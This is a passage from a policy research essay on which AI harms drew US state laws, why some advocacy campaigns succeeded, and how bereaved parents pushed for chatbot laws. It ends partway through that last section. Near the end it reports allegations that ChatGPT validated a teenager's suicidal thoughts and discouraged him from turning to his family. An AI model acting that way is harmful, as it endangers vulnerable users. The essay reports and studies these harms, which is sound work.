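# Organized victims, advocacy groups and funders behind AI safeguards: which harms drew binding law, and why

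## Which AI harms have drawn binding law, and who asked for it?

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from the states. Illinois passed the country's first statute on AI in job interviews in 2019, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), and by 2025 state legislatures were enacting well over a hundred AI laws a year. Legislatures have repeatedly outlawed AI-generated sexual images of real people and begun to regulate companion chatbots used by children, and three states have imposed duties on the companies most likely to build a catastrophically dangerous system. Civil-rights groups were seeking broad protection against algorithmic discrimination before most people had used a chatbot, but most of those efforts have failed or been narrowed. The organizations behind these demands represent different people and have different funders, which may partly explain the uneven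 results.

One set of advocates works on present harm, the damage AI systems are already doing to people. Their campaigns have little else in common. Parents whose children died after long exchanges with chatbots want limits on what the products may do with minors. Victims of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of a real person, want the images removed and their makers punished. Consumer groups and organizations for older people worry about cloned voices and other AI-assisted fraud. Actors, musicians and their unions object to digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Civil-rights organizations object to algorithmic discrimination, in which software that screens job applicants, tenants, borrowers or patients treats some people worse because of their race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Each campaign has a constituency,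 the people a safeguard would benefit, and a constituency is organized when groups speak for it and can mobilize it. Some campaigns also have an identifiable victim, a named person whose injury can be told as a story. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her low is more often a statistical victim, known only as part of a rate.

The other set works on catastrophic risk, the chance that an advanced AI system causes or enables mass death, vast damage or loss of human control. This smaller network consists of AI-safety organizations such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety, some researchers, and a handful of legislators. Philanthropists provide most of its funding. Anthropic provides some, although it is itself a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models (statutes draw the line by computing power or revenue). Nearly everyone would benefit from avoiding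 a catastrophe, so no particular group appears at hearings as its victims. Laws of this kind therefore tend to need a policy entrepreneur, a legislator or advocate who commits time and reputation to winning a law whose beneficiaries are not organized. California state senator Scott Wiener is a good example. He authored a safety bill that was vetoed in 2024 and another that was signed in 2025. Outside organizations also have a formal role in California as bill sponsors, which propose a bill and campaign for it, while a legislator authors it. The AI industry and donors who want more regulation also fund super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

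Both sets of advocates wanted binding law, meaning a statute or regulation that someone can be penalized or sued for breaking. A company's public promise to test its models is voluntary, so it does not count. Who enforces a rule matters nearly as much as what the rule requires. Many AI statutes leave enforcement to the state attorney general. A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority, which is why companies fight it hard.

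### Why the evidence comes from the states

Congress has done little. Levy reported for the Associated Press in June that federal legislation had stalled while the states went ahead (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours, according to the startup lobby group Engine (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026).

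The states also allow better comparisons between harms. Fifty legislatures vote on separate bills about separate harms, so a bill on one harm can pass while a bill on another fails in the same legislature in the same year. The European Union's AI Act doesn't allow this comparison because it covers many harms in a single regulation. American disclosure rules also put a good deal of lobbying and campaign money on the public record. However, results from American statehouses may not carry over to countries where parties control legislation more tightly.

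Some apparent campaign successes in 2026 could be the effect of federal policy. The federal government has been pressing for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and a December 2025 executive order threatened state AI laws but left child-safety laws alone. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, suggests that this may have steered legislators toward the exempted subjects, though he adds that children's safety and data centers would probably have drawn attention anyway.

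### What the legislatures enacted

The most detailed public breakdown for 2025 comes from MultiState, a government-affairs firm that follows state bills for its clients. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 1,208 AI-related bills across all fifty states, of which 144, or about 12%, became law. In 2024 legislators introduced 634 such bills and enacted 99, or about 16%, so the number of bills nearly doubled in 2025 while the number of laws rose by less than half. Neither rate is unusual, since MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* puts the average for state bills on any subject at under 15%.

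The largest group of the 144 laws, 67 or about 46%, restricts making or spreading deepfakes. Another 28 place mandates on private companies that develop AI systems or deploy them in their business, and two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern the safety of frontier models. Twenty-two bind only public bodies, such as a California rule that police must disclose when AI wrote a report. The remaining 27 contain no mandate, so they are not binding law in the sense used here. Excluding those and the public-sector laws leaves 95 that put a duty on a private person or company.

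The best breakdown by subject for 2026 still covers only the first half of the year. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Twenty-nine states enacted them, down from 39 a year earlier. Fourteen of the laws dealt with companion chatbots, AI systems that sustain a human-like relationship with the user. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on that subject, so even the year's most active topic had a passage rate of at most 14%, about the same as for ordinary state bills.

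Later figures are higher but less detailed. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 1,539 bills by late November, of which 280 (18%) were enacted. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. California's governor acts on most of the state's bills in September and October, after Brennen's cut-off. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) is a December 1 summary of a technology trade association's annual review, which lists several new California statutes on chatbots and digital replicas.

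MultiState's deepfake total counts sexual images together with election fakes, scams and other uses. Engine writes that "dozens" of states dealt with nonconsensual intimate imagery in the 2025 wave. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure rules, counted fifteen states with new deepfake laws tied to financial fraud, theft of intellectual property or criminal harassment. The table below shows the rough pattern when these uses are separated. Its last column is a judgment based on who bears the duty and what that party must do.

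| Harm | Laws enacted | Main advocates | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Dozens of state laws in 2025 alone; the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | Victims, many of them teenagers, with their parents and groups against sexual abuse | Strong on the person who makes or shares the image; a removal deadline for platforms; few duties on toolmakers |
| Chatbots and children | Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York in 2025; 14 more by July 2026 in Brennen's count | Bereaved parents; children's groups such as Common Sense Media | Moderate and rising: warnings and self-harm protocols, with audits in California and a right to sue in Oregon |
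| Fraud | Some of the deepfake laws that the Transparency Coalition found in fifteen states | Consumer groups and organizations for older people | Falls mainly on the fraudster; Utah's act confirms that fraud committed with AI is still fraud |
| Digital replicas of performers | Several states in 2025; Washington and California in 2026 | Performers and their unions, above all SAG-AFTRA | Moderate: a property right in one's likeness in Washington, disclosure or consent rules elsewhere |
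| Algorithmic discrimination | No new broad law in 2025; Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 act in May 2026 | Civil-rights groups, with consumer and labor allies | Weak and shrinking: mostly notice and disclosure |
| Catastrophic risk | California and New York in 2025; Illinois in 2026 | AI-safety organizations, their funders and a few legislators | Moderate: published safety plans and incident reports, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |

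The number of bills proposed does not explain these outcomes. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies. Bills on automated or "high-risk" decisions, where rules against algorithmic discrimination usually appear, made up 11.7% of them. Chatbot bills made up 3.8% and bills on frontier or foundation models 2.9%. That is about three high-risk bills for every chatbot bill, yet no state enacted a new standalone high-risk framework that year. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" algorithmic discrimination bills failed. Filing a bill takes a legislator little effort, so these shares are better evidence of interest than of a campaign's strength.

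Some narrower rules on discrimination did become law. A 2025 Texas law forbids using AI to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, but a disparate impact (a worse result for one group, regardless of intent) is not enough to show intent under it. Epstein Becker Green, looking only at employment, saw the law tightening in 2026, from disclosure toward audits and affirmative duties not to discriminate. Brennen, by contrast, describes a "near total collapse" of the broad version of the idea.

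The children's campaigns also won laws in states run by both parties, while the safety network won only in a few Democratic states, though these matter a great deal to the industry. Of the fourteen states that passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026, Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in six and Republicans in eight. The three states with frontier safety laws are all Democratic. Connecticut, also Democratic, adopted only one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

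No simple explanation fits every row of the table. Victims of sexual deepfakes are identifiable and sympathetic, and they got the most statutes, as one would expect. But civil-rights groups, which have a large constituency, long experience and professional staff, got the weakest protection in the table. Catastrophic risk has no organized victims, yet its advocates obtained duties on some of the most valuable companies in the world.

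### Why the counts mislead

These findings rely on counts of laws, which are less reliable than they look. For 2025 alone, Brennen and colleagues report 159 AI laws. MultiState lists 144 in its report and 145 on its web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, put the number at roughly 100, and the Transparency Coalition puts it at 73. The Future of Privacy Forum, which counts only bills that directly affect the private sector, had eleven signed by October 2025 and nine more awaiting a governor's decision. The totals differ mostly because the sources use different definitions. MultiState's "AI-related" category includes autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, study committees, budget items and "right to compute" laws, which are meant to restrain regulation. The Future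 of Privacy Forum leaves out changes to criminal statutes, which excludes a large share of the deepfake laws.

A source's scope can change which harm seems to draw the most legislation. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) expressly excludes deepfakes, sexual material and uses of a person's name and likeness, so three of the six rows above would barely appear in its updates or be missing. Epstein Becker Green follows consumer transparency, health care and employment, and concludes that health care was the most active field of 2026, while Brennen concludes that companion chatbots were. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list for five states, showed four enacted entries as of August 3, none of them under civil liberties and consumer protection: the Illinois frontier law, New York's RAISE Act, a New York measure on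 safety requirements for AI developers, and a Virginia law ordering a study. Someone with only that list would conclude that American legislatures worry mainly about catastrophe.

Sources give different counts even for a single harm. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws on September 1. California and New York acted in 2025, which leaves ten for 2026, whereas Brennen counts fourteen in a broader category that includes "similar" laws. The deepfake figures are further apart. University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which uses preliminary data, counts 64 bills introduced on biometrics and deepfakes together, fewer than the 67 deepfake laws that MultiState says passed. The comparisons above therefore stay within one tracker where possible, because a rate that takes its numerator from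 one source and its denominator from another is unreliable.

Counts of introduced bills can also mislead, because New York and several other states use companion bills, in which each chamber files its own version of one proposal. MultiState counts New York's pairs separately among bills introduced but merges them among laws enacted, so its 12% enactment rate understates the chance that a given proposal passes. Supporters of preemption cite the roughly one thousand bills introduced as proof of an unmanageable patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) disputes that view by citing the far smaller number enacted.

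Counts of enacted laws also include weak ones. Colorado is the best example. Its 2024 act would have required companies to run risk-management programs, assess the impact of high-risk systems and take care to prevent discrimination. The replacement that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, is based on notice and disclosure, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A count of laws enacted in 2026 includes this replacement, even though it weakened the state's earlier requirements. Utah is a milder example. Its AI Policy Act already made clear that a person who commits fraud with AI is still guilty of fraud, and required certain professionals to tell consumers when they use AI. A 2025 law kept those duties in force by extending the act's repeal date to July 2027, yet MultiState lists it among the year's new mandates on private companies.

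The duties on chatbots vary just as much. Most of the 2026 laws build on the first two, from California and New York, and require warnings that the user is talking to a machine and procedures for responding to self-harm. California then went much further with "Adam's Law", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only American law that makes operators of companion chatbots assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child-safety audits. A tally of laws counts it the same as a statute that requires only an on-screen notice.

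The count is high partly because each state law has limited reach, which is probably the largest distortion. A state's criminal law against deepfakes generally applies to people who offend in that state or against someone there, so covering the country takes fifty such laws or an act of Congress. Some states also pass separate laws for different kinds of deepfake. There were 67 laws in 2025 and only fifty states, so at least 17 of the laws came from a state that passed another that year.

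California's SB 53 reaches nearly all frontier developers at once because there are few of them, most of the leading American ones have their headquarters in the state, and none would readily give up its customers there. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the law is aimed at events that kill more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also reports that New York quickly followed, with its governor signing the RAISE Act on condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's law. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this type, but according to Engine it endorsed the Illinois one as a form of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set the standard for the country. Counting two laws out of 144, or 1.4%, therefore greatly understates what the safety network achieved in 2025.

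SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. Developers have much freedom in what they write in those frameworks. Chatbot laws, like frontier laws, can have effects beyond the states that pass them. Chatbot companies sell nationally, so Oregon's private right of action or California's audits may change a product for children in states that have passed nothing. The extent of this effect is not yet known, because most of the chatbot statutes have not taken effect. Of the twelve that Tobey and colleagues compared on September 1, only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine begin in 2027.

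## Why do some harms gain organized advocates and others not?

American political scientists used to treat the formation of interest groups as close to automatic. David Truman argued in 1951 that people who share a hardship become aware of one another and, if they care enough, form an association. The economist Mancur Olson rejected this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a shared interest does not give any single member a reason to contribute to pursuing it, and that the problem gets worse as the group grows. Since then, many researchers have tried to explain how some groups organize despite this problem.

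### Olson's inequality

Olson's argument depends on the idea of a public good, which reaches everyone in a group if it reaches anyone. Laws are usually public goods. A ban on voice-cloning scams protects people who gave nothing to the campaign as fully as it protects donors. Each person therefore has a reason to free ride, or let others pay.

Suppose a safeguard is worth *V* to a whole group, one member receives a fraction *F* of that value, and winning the safeguard costs *C*. She will fund the campaign by herself only if her gain, *F* × *V*, exceeds *C*. Even then, she will tend to spend too little for the group, because she ignores what the others gain. If she receives a fifth of the benefit, she stops spending once another dollar would bring the group less than five dollars.

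Suppose a safeguard is worth $100 million, shared equally among 10 million people, and a campaign to pass it costs $1 million. Each person stands to gain $10, but paying for the whole campaign would be worthwhile only for someone who stood to gain more than $1 million, or 1% of the total benefit. If everyone gave ten cents, that would cover the cost and return a hundred times as much, but nobody can count on the others to give. If each dollar raises the odds of success by one in a million, a person who gives $1 can expect a thousandth of a cent in return.

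Now suppose that one company would have to spend $5 million to comply. It has nobody to free ride on, and it comes out ahead even if it spends $4 million to stop a bill that would otherwise pass, although the public would gain twenty times what the company would lose. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Special interest politics* has a similar example, in which a pollution rule is worth $10 to every American and costs ten companies $8 million each. The companies could in principle free ride on one another, but each has enough at stake to fund a $1 million lobbying effort by itself.

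The inequality includes only a member's own gains, which is a serious limitation when the campaigners are parents, volunteers and philanthropists. In the first example, each dollar produces an expected $100 of benefit for the group, so a donor who values a stranger's dollar at more than one cent would give. Olson expected little from such motives, and observed that no major modern state had been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. But a lobbying campaign can run on a few generous gifts, without the large share of citizens' income that a state needs.

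Olson's claim about group size has held up less well than his claim about free riding. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) showed that size hurts a group when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. The cost of lobbying hardly rises with that number. A bill that protects ten million people may cost no more to pass than one that protects ten thousand, and the bigger group is more likely to include somebody willing and able to pay. If one person in a million would fund a campaign, a group of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10 million almost always does.

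Groups also organize more easily when some members will give much more than others. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who want a $125 program and would give an average of $5 each. If everyone would give exactly $5, buying it takes 25 people. If their generosity varies, the 20 most generous are enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous are enough in a group of 10,000. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, reached a compatible result for groups that lobby against each other. When the cost of lobbying rises with the square of the effort or faster, the larger group is more effective even if its members must divide the prize.

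Oliver and Marwell note, however, that extra members make no difference when collective action requires more than anyone in the group can or will contribute. The number of beneficiaries is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether a group will organize. It matters more whether a few of them have a great deal at stake or a great deal of money, and whether they know they belong to the group. Performers know that they are performers, but a tenant may not know that a scoring program rejected their application.

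### Members, patrons and entrepreneurs

Olson thought that the large lobbies of his day existed because people had joined them for reasons other than lobbying. Unions could often require workers to pay dues, and other organizations offered selective incentives, which are benefits only members can get. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, gives the example of AARP, the association for retired Americans, and its sister association for retired teachers. Their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, mainly because older people wanted the insurance, tours and discounts. Such organizations can take up a new harm at little extra expense because they already have members, staff and income. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA already had all three when digital replicas appeared.

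Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, doubted that selective incentives explained most citizen groups, his term for groups open to people of any occupation. In 1980 and 1981 he surveyed national membership associations and received usable answers from 564. Only about 15% of the citizen groups offered insurance, and they earned about 1% of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services to individuals.

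Outside patrons helped pay to start 89% of the citizen groups, compared with 34% of the groups whose members worked in profit-making business. In 1980, individual donors, foundations, government agencies and other associations still supplied 43% of the citizen groups' revenue, compared with 3% for the business groups. Individuals were the most willing to fund new groups, while government agencies mostly supported existing ones.

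Patrons rarely fund views they do not share, and they can withdraw their support. In the 1960s the United Auto Workers funded much of the organizing by Students for a Democratic Society. When the student group became too radical for the union, the grants ended and the group's staff collapsed almost at once. A campaign that depends on one or two patrons may therefore ask for what those patrons want, even if its supposed beneficiaries would choose something else.

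Walker's data also make it harder to claim that organized groups cause laws. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in his survey formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare. A new law can prompt advocates to organize, so an organization that defends an AI statute today may have played no part in passing it. In Walker's view, the push for change came from inside government as often as from outside it.

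Walker's survey could reach only groups that had survived until 1980, so it cannot show how many groups with patrons failed. It also left out unions, companies and groups active in a single state, all of which matter in the fights over state AI laws. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, a survey of people who had founded public interest groups, rejects any strong version of his argument. Patrons had prompted many of the groups, but most existed because an independent entrepreneur had decided to start one. The two surveys could both be right, since a founder may have the idea first and then look for money. *Resources and Agendas* (2021) takes Walker's lasting point to be that how a group organizes depends on its circumstances. Some interests have ready members, while others need patronage or other resources.

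### Who gains and who pays

The opposition also matters. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few or dispersed over many. He set out the scheme most fully in the last chapter of a 1980 book. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that, for the book, he had sent students to find out how government agencies really made their decisions.

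The scheme has four types, illustrated here with examples from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. In interest-group politics, a few would gain and a few would lose, so both sides organize, as they do over telecommunications rules. In client politics, a few would gain and everyone else would lose a little, and the beneficiaries often get their way unnoticed, as with spending on rivers and harbors. In majoritarian politics, such as increases in welfare, gains and losses are both spread widely, so neither side has much reason to organize and general opinion counts for more. In entrepreneurial politics, such as closing a tax loophole, many would gain a little and a few would lose a lot. Olson's inequality suggests that such laws should almost never pass. Wilson credited those that do to a skilled entrepreneur who exploits a scandal or crisis, puts the opponents on the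 defensive and ties the bill to values that nearly everyone holds.

The table places a typical bill on each of the six harms in one of Wilson's cells.

| Harm | Who would gain | Who would pay | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Anyone with a photograph online, especially women and girls | People who make or share the images | Majoritarian; entrepreneurial if platforms or toolmakers must pay |
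| Chatbots and children | Families with children | A small number of chatbot companies | Entrepreneurial |
| Fraud | Nearly every consumer | Fraudsters | Majoritarian; entrepreneurial if banks, phone companies or AI companies become liable |
| Digital replicas | Performers | Studios, record labels and AI companies | Interest-group |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Job applicants, tenants, borrowers and patients | Software vendors and the businesses that use their products | Entrepreneurial |
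| Catastrophic risk | Everyone, including people not yet born | A handful of frontier developers | Entrepreneurial |

Legislators can move a bill from one of Wilson's cells to another by changing who must comply. A deepfake law that punishes the people who make the images has few organized opponents, since those people do not hire lobbyists. If the same bill requires app stores to remove "nudify" tools, large companies have a reason to oppose it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter in the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, drops Wilson's axes because politics partly determines who bears a policy's costs. The distribution of costs therefore cannot be an independent cause of the politics. The chapter instead sorts issues by whether supporters and opponents are organized.

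Of the six harms, the change matters most for algorithmic discrimination. The benefits are spread over millions of people, which puts it in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell. But civil-rights groups have represented many of those people for decades, so by the textbook's measure this is interest-group politics. Supporters should at least have been evenly matched with opponents, which makes their poor results harder to explain. The burden is also unusual because software vendors would share it with thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, who already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations.

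None of the six safeguards fits client politics. Federal preemption of state AI laws comes closer, because a few companies would save a great deal, while the people who lost any protection might never hear about it.

The textbook also states what it calls the Golden Rule of American politics, which is that the system responds to organized groups and ignores the rest. The one exception it allows is that politicians may protect unorganized voters if they expect those voters to become angry and to know whom to blame by the next election. Parents worried about chatbots might fit that description even if few belong to any group.

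### Does one named victim count for more than a statistic?

Psychologists have a different explanation for why some harms attract support, which is that people tend to give more help to identifiable victims than to statistical ones (the identifiable victim effect). The best-known evidence comes from four experiments by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people around a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them by letter to donate some of it to Save the Children. One letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Another gave figures on hunger affecting millions of people in Africa.

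In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among those who didn't read it, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and people who read the figures gave $1.17. The lesson nearly closed this gap by reducing gifts to Rokia to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures hardly changed, at $1.26. A second experiment, with 99 people, tested whether the lesson's wording had caused the drop and found no sign that it had.

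Adding statistics to Rokia's story also reduced donations. In the third experiment, 159 people gave an average of $2.38 when they saw her story alone, $1.14 when they saw only the figures and $1.43 when they saw both. In the fourth, 165 participants first answered either arithmetic questions, to put them in a calculating frame of mind, or questions about their feelings, to put them in an emotional one. Gifts to Rokia averaged $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while gifts in response to the figures stayed near $1.50. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for a large group.

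Later studies found a much smaller effect or none. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 effects and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect appeared mainly under narrow conditions, such as when the victim was a photographed child who lived in poverty and bore little blame for it. Maier and colleagues then tried to replicate the 2007 paper, *Sympathy and callousness*, and FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as failed. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in their data, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%, compared with about 6% in Small and colleagues' first experiment.

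Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with a correction for publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, and the average fell to 0.002. That figure deserves some caution because Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the statistical method they used pulls estimates toward zero, so a result near zero doesn't establish that there is no effect. But other evidence also suggests little or no effect. A replication of a related experiment, with 1,835 Americans, found that neither naming the victim nor showing one child instead of eight changed how much people said they would give. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed in field experiments.

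People seem to feel more for an identified victim. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that identifying a victim raised emotion but not willingness to donate. In one experiment, a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work did, but readers were willing to give less in response to the letter. *The elusive power of the individual victim* is more relevant to lawmaking because it measured support for policies as well as donations and volunteering. It found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many.

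### What victims do in a legislature

Victims can still matter to lawmaking. The experiments measure what an average stranger does with a few dollars, usually in private. A mother who testifies before a committee speaks to perhaps a dozen legislators, who then have to vote in public. She can answer the industry's witnesses and come back the following year, and she may also be a voter in the chairman's district.

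Victims can also help a cause in ways that don't depend on the public feeling more for one person than for a thousand. If they sue, they can force a company to hand over internal documents that legislative staff could not get, and the lawsuit can lead the company to prefer a predictable statute to a jury trial. Victims can also lend their names to legislation. Congress named its main program for people with HIV after Ryan White, an Indiana teenager who had caught the virus from a blood product, and his case made it harder to argue that patients had brought the disease on themselves.

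Olson's theory also does not easily explain why bereaved parents are often the first to campaign for a new safeguard. Candace Lightner, for example, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, soon after a drunk driver killed her daughter. No law can bring back a parent's child, so the parent's own material gain is close to zero, and Olson's inequality predicts that such parents would be among the last people to campaign. Oliver and Marwell's version of the theory can account for them because it depends only on how much a person is willing to contribute, whatever the motive, but it does not explain why grief makes some people willing.

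A named victim's presence in a successful campaign is weak evidence that the campaign succeeded because of the victim. Legislators choose whom to invite to testify, and they may attach a victim's name to a bill that already has the votes. It would be better to compare harms that had such witnesses with harms that did not, while considering how strongly companies resisted each bill.

### Focusing events

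In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a danger of greater harm, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event can push an issue onto the agenda quickly, and it gives groups that were losing the argument a chance to reopen it.

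Birkland found that a disaster's effect on policy depends on who is there to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 helped environmental groups break a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did as much damage or more, but no comparable group of advocates pressed for preventive laws, and policy changed less.

Corporate scandals can work in a similar way. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for subjects on which organized business usually wins because the public is not paying attention. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, he compares scandals to earthquakes that release existing pressure, and AI regulation is one of his cases. The Niskanen Center also interviewed Culpepper and Taeku Lee, his co-author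 on a book about the subject, in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*. According to the introduction to that interview, the record of turning outrage over scandals into policy is mixed, especially in the United States.

AI harms differ in how well they fit Birkland's definition. A teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot is a much smaller event than an oil spill, but the press can report it because it happened on a particular date and involves an identifiable family and company. Hiring software that ranks disabled applicants slightly lower harms them continuously and may never become news.

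### People who do not exist yet

Averting a catastrophe would benefit people alive now, and advocates can argue for it on that ground alone. But if humanity has a long future, most of the beneficiaries have not been born, so they cannot join a group, give money, vote or testify. Living people can also be hard to organize. The Political Analyst's Toolkit gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a badly organized group, because its members do not yet know they belong to it.

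Future people change only one side of Olson's inequality. Adding a billion of them to the earlier example, each gaining $10, raises the safeguard's value from $100 million to $10.1 billion. No living person gains more, so nobody acting out of self-interest has more reason to pay. The larger group doesn't help in the way Oliver and Marwell describe either, because future people bring no resources. But for a donor who counts future people equally, each dollar now buys an expected $10,100 of benefit instead of $100. The money is therefore more likely to come from a few people with unusual moral views than from a mass membership.

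Under Walker's account, patrons can pay someone to speak for future people, but nobody can check whether the speaker represents them well. Future people cannot quit or complain as members of an ordinary group can, so the patron's judgment about what they need replaces their own. In Wilson's terms, they are the most dispersed beneficiaries possible, and a legislator who helps them can be rewarded only by living voters, donors or historians.

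Psychological research, to the extent it holds up, also suggests that future people are less likely to attract advocates. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked for donations to house a needy family through the charity Habitat for Humanity. Some people were told that the charity had already chosen the family, and others that it would choose later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet people gave more when it had already been chosen. Future people are far less determined than that family, since today's decisions affect who will be born. If such effects are as small as the later replications suggest, though, this handicap matters less than having no one to testify.

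The worst catastrophe could not serve as the focusing event that prompts a law, because it might leave no legislature to pass one. Advocates would have to rely on near misses, laboratory findings or smaller disasters, and the victims of a smaller disaster would be present-day people.

### Predictions that the cases could refute

Each theory gives a prediction about the six harms.

- Olson's theory favors small groups with large individual stakes. Where companies resist a bill, performers should therefore win stronger duties than families with children or job applicants do. Chatbot laws that impose heavier duties than digital-replica laws would count against it.
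- If Walker is right about patrons, campaigns for people with no organization of their own should need outside money both to start and to last. Parents or victims who won binding law before any patron supported them would be evidence against this.
- Wilson's scheme implies that a bill against scattered wrongdoers will pass easily and that a bill on the same harm will stall once it puts the cost on a few large companies. The prediction fails if duties on platforms and toolmakers pass about as often as criminal penalties do.
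- On the identifiable victim theory, harms with named victims should produce law sooner, and stronger law, than harms without them when the opposition is similar. Catastrophic risk is the hardest case for it.
- Birkland's work suggests that laws will follow soon after a sudden, well-publicized event, provided that an organized group is ready to use it. If they instead follow other states' statutes or threats of federal preemption, with no such event beforehand, then focusing events explain little.

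## How did bereaved parents and children's groups win chatbot laws?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a strong attachment to a character on Character.AI, where users chat with invented personalities. His story became widely known that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) recounts. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders.

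Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that defense in May 2025 and let Garcia proceed under product liability, the law on injuries caused by defective goods. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the ruling as a reason to think the state could regulate chatbots too.

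Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family.

On September 16, 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) calls it the first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. AI companies declined to appear, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. By then the Raines had set up a foundation in their son's name (Raine, *Written Testimony* (2025)). Two days after the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, cited the parents' testimony in letters demanding internal documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Senator Josh Hawley's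 office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025)).

The companies began to change their products voluntarily, before any California law required it. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and in October 2025 Character.AI said it would bar users under 18. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, passing on reports from parents and asking for 16 voluntary safeguards, including independent audits.

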